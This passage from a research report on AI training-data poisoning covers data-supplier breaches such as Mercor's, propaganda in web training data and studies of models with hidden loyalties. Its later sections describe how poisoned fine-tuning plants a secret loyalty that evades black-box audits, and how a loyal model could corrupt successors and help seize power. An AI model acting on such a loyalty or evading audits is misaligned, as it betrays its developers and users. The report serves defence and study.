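The version matters because a company can retrain a model and keep its name. The system prompt matters because it was the only difference between the poisoned and clean data in Phantom Transfer. A dishonest supplier would leave the prompt out of the record. The buyer could test the record by running the stated model with the stated prompt and comparing the output with the supplied data, but a slight slant would be hard to detect, and the supplier may have used a model that is no longer available.

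A digital signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that provenance tools improve transparency without establishing that a system behaves safely. An honest supplier may also not know that its generator is poisoned. In that case an accurate record doesn't prevent the attack, but once someone discovers the poisoning, every buyer can use the record to identify which examples to remove and which models to retrain.

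## The Mercor breach and suppliers shared by several developers

In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, a San Francisco company that was selling training data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Press reports and Mercor's statements describe a theft, and there is no known evidence that anyone poisoned the data. But the breach shows that an intruder can break into a company that supplies several competing developers.

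Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts as contractors. They write examples for AI models to learn from and grade the models' answers, so the company's data goes mainly into post-training.

### How the intruders got in

The attack began with two software tools that many other companies also use. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. This gave the group the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and has 97 million downloads a month. The group then published two altered versions of LiteLLM that searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

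LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, but this is probably a mistake, because Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

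### What they took, and how the developers responded

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It also reports that the breach may have exposed how several developers select and label their training data.

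Mercor (2026) gave a much milder account in June, after an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It found that the intruder had obtained sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, because many customers have contractors work on the customers' own platforms. Mercor had a reason to play the breach down because it was facing lawsuits, though the gang also had a reason to exaggerate. It remains unclear how much the hackers learned about the developers' methods.

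Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days and opened an inquiry. It later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. The evidence for an inquiry at Anthropic is weaker. The Next Web mentions one in its summary, but the article reports only that Anthropic had not commented. Anthropic also declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal. Writing in the Journal, Bindley (2026, *USA*) counted at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor by late April.

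Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances. Mercor said in June that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure.

### Copying data and altering it

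An intruder who can copy a supplier's data can't necessarily poison it. Altering the data so that it changes a customer's model would take several further things:

- Permission to change files. Copying a file only requires permission to read it. The altered versions of LiteLLM collected cloud keys and database passwords, and some of these may have allowed changes, but Mercor's statements mention only downloads.
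- The right timing. Changing Mercor's copy does nothing to data that a customer has already received. The intruder had about a week to find data that was still waiting for delivery.
- Access to the customer's platform, if the contractors work there. The intruder would need a contractor's or employee's login for that platform.
- Poison that gets past the supplier's reviewers and the developer's filters, and still has an effect after the rest of training.

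Supplying enough poisoned samples would probably be the easiest part of the attack. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts, and a program could insert that many into a database in seconds.

The theft could also help a later attack. Halborn (2026), a security company, suggests that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it more effectively. This is plausible because, for example, an attacker with a copy of the grading instructions would know which answers reviewers accept. However, Halborn did not observe this happening.

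### The same developers buy from the same suppliers

Mercor's main competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. In *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, Palazzolo also names Turing and Invisible, and describes another supplier, Appen, and its work for Chinese developers. The table shows who reportedly buys from the three suppliers whose customers are best documented. It draws on the reports on Mercor, the encyclopedia article *Surge AI* and, for Scale, Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*.

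| Developer | Mercor | Surge AI | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | customer | customer | began leaving in 2025 |
| Google | customer | customer | cut back in 2025 |
| Anthropic | customer | customer | not reported |
| Meta | left in 2026 | customer | owns 49% |
| Microsoft | not reported | customer | long-standing customer |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each appear in both the Mercor and Surge columns. An attacker who compromised either company could reach all three developers.

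OpenAI and Google moved work away from Scale after Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the company in June 2025. Sacra, an investment research firm, explains that customers give such suppliers unreleased model outputs, safety data and plans, which they don't want a competitor to see. The stake could also have given Meta a way to tamper with its rivals' data, though nobody has reported that it did. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. Some of that growth may have come from developers leaving Scale, in which case they replaced one shared supplier with another.

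Suppliers with different names can also belong to the same company. Surge owns Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid, so a developer that bought data from all four would be buying from one company.

Suppliers are also beginning to sell training environments, which are simulated software in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs these environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Surge works on them too. If a developer buys both preference labels and environments from one supplier, an attacker at that supplier has access to two kinds of training data. Poisoning two stages of training can work even when poisoning either one alone fails.

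The market for synthetic data is harder to map. Anthropic, for instance, does not name its private suppliers. A company that sells human-written data may also use a model for part of the work, so its customers could depend on a model they have never heard of.

### Contractors under false names

A poisoner could get hired by a supplier instead of hacking it. Surge's revenue reached $1.2 billion in 2024, and it had about 110 employees in 2025, so contractors presumably do most of its work. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue.

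US courts have convicted people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. Those workers were mostly after wages, and the cases did not involve poisoned training data. But the same method might work on a data supplier that recruits online. At Mercor, an impostor would have to get past screening and interviews conducted by AI. If the hackers really have the interview recordings and identity documents they claim to have, they could try to pass as experts whom Mercor has already approved. Mercor reported in June that it had no evidence of anyone using the stolen data fraudulently.

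An attacker might need only one false identity. At 20 tasks a day, a contractor could write 200 poisoned prompts in two working weeks. The contractor would need to be on the right project, and the reviewers would have to miss a run of strange prompts from the same person. Ten identities would make that pattern harder to see, but each would have to pass the supplier's checks.

Lawyers for the contractors allege that Mercor monitored their computers and took screenshots, and Mercor disputes the allegation as speculative. Such monitoring could help catch an impostor, but it also creates more private data for hackers to steal.

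### Ten suppliers and one generator

Suppose a developer buys data from ten separately owned companies, and six of them use the same generator. An attacker who poisons the generator in a way that carries over into its output corrupts six of the ten sources with one compromise. The guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues fails once half the sources are corrupt, so it would not hold here. A subcontractor shared by the six companies would have the same effect.

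Their filter, which keeps only sources close to at least half of the others, could then make things worse. All six poisoned sources come from the same generator, so each is close to five of the other nine, and the filter keeps it. If the poison makes these sources measurably different from the honest ones, each honest source is close to only three others, and the filter discards it. The developer then trains only on poisoned sources. Voting among ten separately trained models would also fail, by six votes to four.

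A developer that knew about the generator could count the six companies as one source. It would then have five sources, of which one, or 20%, is corrupted. With a million samples from each and the simplified s(n) used earlier, the error would be at most 2.2 percentage points above the best possible. But the developer could use only a million of the six million samples that depend on the generator.

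### Large suppliers and small ones

A good argument for buying from a few large suppliers is that they can afford security teams, outside audits and identity checks that hundreds of small companies could not. Whether this outweighs the danger of a shared failure depends on the attack.

Suppose each small supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and a large one has a 1% chance because its security is better. These figures are invented for illustration.

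| Arrangement | Chance that at least one source is corrupted | Chance that at least half are corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent small suppliers | 40% | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Ten small suppliers, six sharing a generator that also has a 5% risk | 43% | about 1 in 20 |
| One large supplier for everything | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If the developer compares sources or trains separate models that vote, the last column matters most, and the independent suppliers are far safer. But if the developer pools all the data and the attacker needs only a few hundred samples for a backdoor, one corrupted source may be enough, which makes the large supplier a much better choice. Since most developers pool their data, the argument for large suppliers is stronger than the theory of corrupted sources implies.

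A compromise at a large supplier can reach all its customers in the same week, which makes the supplier a more attractive target. Size also doesn't guarantee good security. Mercor was worth $10 billion when the hackers broke in, and it lists round-the-clock monitoring and an audit of outside software among the steps it took in response.

### Contracts, signatures and spot checks

Contracts between developers and data suppliers are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell which protections are already common. The most useful term would probably require the supplier to name every subcontractor and generator, including the generator's version, and to report changes. Without it, the developer in the example can't know that six of its sources are really one. A contract could also require the supplier to report after a breach whether the intruder could have changed data, and to keep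 old copies of the data so that the customer can check. If it also limited how much any one contractor may contribute, an attacker would need more identities.

Signed deliveries would protect data from tampering after it has passed review. The supplier signs a hash of each file with a secret key, and the developer rejects any file that doesn't match. The key has to be stored where an intruder in the supplier's ordinary systems can't reach it. Signing wouldn't protect against a dishonest contractor, because the supplier would sign the poisoned examples along with the rest.

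After the attack, LiteLLM compared each of its earlier releases with the original source code, published hashes for them, and began signing one of the forms in which it distributes the program. The attackers had uploaded their versions directly to the download site without changing the official source code, so comparing the two would have exposed the tampering. A data supplier could similarly compare each delivery with what its contractors originally submitted. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version escaped the attack because its components were fixed at specific, older versions. Developers could likewise fix the version of each dataset they use rather than accept updates automatically.

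Many of Mercor's customers already keep the work on their own platforms, which limits what an intruder at Mercor can reach. Mercor's published improvements cover passwords, networks, testing and monitoring, but not signed deliveries. Mercor also gave each customer separate findings, which may have covered the integrity of that customer's data.

Developers can also have their own experts check a random sample of each delivery. If 200 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. If 250 of a million are poisoned, even a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance, and reaching 95% takes a sample of about 12,000. Spot checks therefore suit small, expensive expert datasets much better than large ones. They also work only if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned example, which would be impossible with examples such as the plain lists of numbers that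 taught a model to answer one user in German.

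## State propaganda in training data

A developer can ask a data supplier who wrote its text, but has no one to ask about the open web, where governments publish millions of articles a year. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, is the best-documented case of one organisation spreading its text over more than a hundred websites. Researchers disagree about whether its operators were targeting language models, and there is little evidence that any model has learned from it. There is better evidence that models pick up the slant of newspapers that a government openly controls.

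### The Pravda network

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign influence campaigns, exposed it in February 2024 as a group of 193 websites, according to Ridl. A year later, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own. Viginum found that a single company in Russian-occupied Crimea, TigerWeb, administers them.

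The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. Few people read them. One of the English sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the group concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood large language models (LLMs) with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming".

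That conclusion is an inference from a huge output and a tiny audience, which could have other explanations. The operators use search-engine optimisation, so they may have wanted higher search rankings. They also started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few propagandists would have been thinking about chatbots. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

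The clearest evidence of intent comes from people who are not known to run the Pravda network. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Pravda republishes Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs the network. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The documents set out plans to influence search engines and chatbots with sites that imitate Wikipedia, and with about 200,000 web pages for Germany. The agency's operation is separate from Pravda.

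### Why one audit found 34% and another 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

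Alyukov and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the prompts. One NewsGuard prompt, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", assumed that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and requested a yes or no. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts, 300 in all, either assumed the false claim or tried to get the chatbot to spread it. All 151 bad answers could in principle have come from those prompts, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how chatbots answer neutral questions.

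The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

They then looked at which questions produced links to Pravda sites.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
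|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Copilot gave 28 of these 34 answers, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that searches return less reliable ones. They found little evidence of grooming, which they would expect to produce Pravda links across all types of question.

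This shows where a chatbot is likely to cite Pravda, but it is weak evidence about what the operators want. A propagandist hoping to reach chatbots would have good reason to invent stories that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the operators are doing this deliberately, but they argue that the network copies everything, whether or not Western media cover it, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would be more selective. The two explanations are compatible, since an operator can fill a data void without having looked for it.

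### The audits of 2026

Later audits confirm how much the results depend on the choice of questions. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a fake human-rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and put them to five models in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the total at 3,000 answers. OpenAI objected that the model Demos tested was retired and had never been the public ChatGPT.

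GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that only pro-Kremlin sites cover. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Both models repeated the sites' claims in about 70% of their answers, but Claude flagged or contradicted them much more often. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, sometimes finding no evidence of a capture and sometimes stating it as fact.

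| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each with one neutral and two loaded prompts | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 17% endorsed or legitimised the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 256 | 70% repeated the claim, including 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) that presented it as true |

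None of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user would see propaganda, because nobody knows how often people ask such questions.

### Live search and training

A chatbot may repeat a claim because it learned it in training, or because it searched the web when a user asked and summarised what it found. Only the first involves data poisoning, and these audits mostly measured the second. NewsGuard says the network targets the chatbots' "retrieved data". One chatbot in its audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. A developer could not have trained and released a model on the article in that time, so the chatbot must have found it by searching.

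*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined training data directly. It found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 in November 2025. The chatbots of early 2025 could therefore have learned very little from the network through Common Crawl, though newer models could have learned more. Even 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a Common Crawl release of two billion pages.

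DFRLab also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, so most Pravda articles were too recent to test. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

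DFRLab takes the failure as a sign that a page in the archive may never reach a model. That may be right, since Meta filters its data, but the test can't establish it, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. The Doppelgänger pages could have been in that data without the model being able to recite them.

A developer can stop a search tool from using a site by blocking it, but that doesn't necessarily keep the site's claims out of the tool's answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claims hardly changed. Other sites may have carried the same stories. The sample was small, and GDI draws no conclusion from it.

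### State media in a Chinese training set

The strongest evidence about training comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. The researchers first compared two collections of Chinese articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. One collection had about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and the other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

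They split every document into overlapping sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, the similarity of two documents is

similarity = shared sequences / √(n × m)

where n and m are the numbers of sequences in each. Waight and colleagues counted a match at 0.2 or above. A web page with 900 sequences and an article with 400 would have to share 120 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

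About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated articles. Most contained passages from the articles, not complete copies. Among documents on political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for documents about meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts copies of the state's text anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

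To test whether such text changes a model, they continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and on other documents from CulturaX. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. When a version had been trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also moved the model in that direction, but less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

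The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful part of this experiment because it separates the effect of government scripts from that of Chinese news in general. But the model's exposure to the chosen documents was unrealistic. It trained on nothing else at the end of pretraining, when examples tend to have the most influence. In a real training run, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others.

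### The same question in two languages

Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete between 3% and 10% of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media, which suggests that their training data included such text. The researchers also reasoned that if Chinese state media had influenced a model, its answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

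They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable one. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These models are old, but the researchers report on the project's website that they repeated the test with newer ones.

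People who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without any state control. A comparison of 37 countries helps separate this possibility from the effect of state control. In each country, at least 70% of the national language's speakers live there. Where the press is less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press is freest, their answers showed no such difference or were slightly more favourable in English.

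This is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from other countries in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone and base their argument on all of them together. Taken together, the studies seem to show convincingly that state-controlled media shift models' answers, but they do not show how large the shift is in any commercial model.

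They also believe the influence has so far been unintentional. If so, it isn't data poisoning as defined here, because the Chinese government wrote the articles for human readers, not to change a model.

### One text on many websites

The Pravda network is a distributed injection from about 150 sources if each domain counts as one. But one company administers the sites and much of their content is identical, so a developer who can link them can treat them as one source and block them together. The operators keep adding domains, so the developer would have to keep updating the blocklist.

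The Chinese case is harder because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. A developer who blocked all of those sites would still train on about 2.7 million documents with the same phrases, from sites whose only connection to the government may be that somebody copied its text. Even if these sites are technically independent, their agreement may not be independent evidence for a claim. Comment injection already undermines the rule of trusting what appears on many sites, and here the rule fails without an attacker posting anything.

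CulturaX still had this problem after deduplication. As with comments, a program that compares whole pages will miss a copied paragraph. It will also miss translations, and the Pravda network translates its articles into dozens of languages.

The effect of deduplication also depends on how much data the program compares at once. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a widely used pair of training datasets. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the data repeatedly. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million articles. Developers could easily do this, though one copy of each article would remain in the training data.

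### Why a government need not hide

A government that controls its domestic press can publish under its own name, in large quantities and without a paywall, and crawlers will collect the result. It needs no false identities or covert sites. It can also raise its share of the data by censoring other sources. If the government wrote 100 of the 1,000 web pages that discuss a law, and censorship removes 600 of the others, its share rises from 10% to 25%.

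*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this effect in Russian. Most Russian-language web pages come from inside Russia, where the law suppresses views that contradict the official position on subjects such as LGBT rights. According to the paper, the remaining text is disproportionately likely to reflect the state's view. The model's developers therefore filtered their Russian data by topic as well as by website.

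Independent publishers can also raise the proportion of state propaganda in training data by blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues sorted state-owned and state-funded outlets into those with independent editors, such as the BBC, and those that a government controls. In English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, in late 2024, came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. The two groups together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for subjects that few other sources cover.

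### Smaller languages

In languages with little text online, one or a few governments can supply a large part of it.

| Language | Pages from state media | Pages from controlled state media |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |

For comparison, state media supply 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, where there is far more text from other sources. Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own websites, so their figures leave out copies on other sites. The pages in one row may come from more than one government. The classification has treated the US broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled since 2025.

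Li and colleagues did not train a model, and a large share of the pages does not prove a large effect on one. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest for languages that have little training data and are spoken mostly in one country. In their pretraining experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share its characters, such as Japanese. Someone testing a model in English could therefore miss much of the slant.

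Li and colleagues also simulated live search by giving four models state media articles to read before asking them about 251 disputed territories. The answers differed less between languages when the models read articles from all the claimants than when they read articles only from the country associated with the question's language, but they also agreed with Wikipedia less often. Balancing one government's propaganda with another's may therefore make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

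### Opinions and backdoors

All of this evidence concerns behavior that ordinary questions reveal. The language of a question affects the answer, but it is not a hidden trigger, because anyone can find the difference by asking the same question in two languages. None of these researchers found a backdoor caused by state media, or reported looking for one.

The 250-document experiment, which DFRLab cites as a reason to worry about Pravda, tested a rare trigger. Training data contains many other documents about Ukraine or Xi Jinping, so the effect of slanted documents on these subjects probably depends heavily on their share of the total on each subject.

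False stories that nobody else covers may be an exception. Few other documents mention the village of Volnoye, so little in the training data would correct a model that had learned something false about it. Llama could recite the RT article, which suggests that a few dozen copies of a text might be enough for a model to memorise it. But a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence won't necessarily assert the article's claims when a user asks about them.

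A single company got 40,000 pages into Common Crawl through the Pravda network, 160 times the number of documents used in the gibberish experiment. It is unknown how many of those pages would pass a developer's filters.

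## Hidden loyalties: what a lone actor, an insider and a state could each do

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, called the principal. It is harder to detect than the slant that propaganda in training data gives a model, which anyone can find by asking the right questions. Researchers have built a limited form of secret loyalty in the laboratory using tens of thousands of poisoned samples, far more than a simple backdoor needs and probably more than a lone actor could get into a training set.

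One released model has behaved a little as if it had a hidden loyalty, apparently by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), xAI called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

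### A loyalty that passes to later models

Tom Davidson describes a much more dangerous version in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee of an AI company, a misaligned AI system or some combination of these. Davidson is most concerned about three attacks:

- An always-active loyalty: the model pursues the principal's interests all the time, without a trigger.
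- A loyalty set off by a password: the model behaves normally until a secret password appears in its input. An insider could put the password into the company's code after release, and copies of the model that read it could pass it on to other copies.
- A password that removes the safeguards: the model then obeys whatever instructions follow. An insider could use such a model to help plant a loyalty in a later one.

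The third attack worries Davidson much less than the other two, but may be harder to prevent.

A hidden loyalty becomes catastrophic in the same way whether a lone actor, an insider or a state planted it. AI companies use their models to help develop new ones. Once models do almost all of this work, a model with a hidden loyalty could tamper with its successors' training so that they share that loyalty. Eventually every advanced model at the company would serve whoever the first model secretly served, and the models could seize power on that party's behalf. Davidson expects this to become possible only when AI systems match human experts at AI research.

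An attacker who wants an ordinary backdoor in every new model has to poison every new training run. If a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models, poisoning one run might be enough, but none of the experiments below tested whether this would happen.

### Why a goal may need more poison than a trigger

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and the behaviour, such as inserting flawed code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year. An attacker who plants a secret loyalty chooses only a goal, and the model has to work out how to serve that goal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) argues that this difference makes some defences useless and others more promising. For example, Neural Cleanse and similar programs search for a trigger, so they have nothing to find when a loyalty is always active.

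But a loyal model gives defenders other things to look for. It could plausibly serve only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people, so a tester can work through a list of them. The model also has to judge whether a situation offers an opportunity and whether acting is too risky. These judgments may leave traces in its written reasoning or internal activity even when it does nothing. To pass its loyalty on to later models, it has to interfere with their training, which developers can monitor closely.

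The post also argues that a loyalty probably takes more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which is a single association, because a goal has to carry over to situations that the training data never showed. More poisoned samples give a filter more chances to catch one, and many would probably have to discuss the principal's interests. One reader objected that a frontier model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is and how its loyal agent would behave. The post's author agreed but said the hard part is making the model adopt the goal and pursue it.

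The claim about quantity is stronger than the claim that the samples would look suspicious, because Phantom Transfer passed on a liking for a country or politician through data that even filters built with good knowledge of the attack could not clean.

### The narrow loyalties of May 2026

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. The models encourage violence, sabotage or similar acts when a user has extreme views that would help this politician if acted on. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. The loyalty is "narrow" because the researchers fixed the situation and the type of response in advance, and the models do no planning for the politician.

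The training set had 60,237 conversations written by other models. About 65% showed the loyal behaviour. In the rest, the model refused to help because the user wasn't an extremist or supported a different politician.

At all three sizes, the models showed the loyal behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They also showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extremist user and at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the refusals showed it in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively. The examples of normal behaviour therefore helped to hide the loyalty, as clean data did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

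Lamerton and Roger then tried black-box audits, which examine only a model's answers. They used five fixed methods, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's reply. They ran each method 30 times on each model, with different amounts of inside information.

| What the auditor knows | Success rate, by method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
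| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that sets off the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 0–17% |

The average in the last row is about 5%, which is low for a single attempt, but an auditor can make many. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 60 attempts would find a loyalty about 95% of the time. Testing 200 possible principals would then take 12,000 attempts, which a program could easily make. In practice the attempts are not independent, because some methods never worked. Lamerton and Roger also had to check every apparent success by hand.

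Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, never set off the loyal behaviour without being told who the politician was. When it was told both the politician and the situation, it set off the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, so a positive result is weak evidence of hidden loyalty in a model with weak safeguards.

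In January, Davidson guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. These results are evidence against that guess for narrow loyalties. An always-active loyalty might be easier to catch because auditors would have more chances to see it.

### Diluting the poison and reading the data

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations mixed with ordinary ones. They kept the number of exposures to poisoned samples at about 48,000 and changed only the amount of ordinary data. To test whether a developer could spot the poison before training, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how worrying each was from 1 to 5.

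| Poisoned share of the data | Loyal behaviour when the conditions were met | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The differences in the second column could be due to chance, so a fourfold dilution did little or nothing to weaken the loyalty. The fixed audit methods did even worse on these models than on the first three. When the politician was known, they succeeded in only 2 of 450 attempts.

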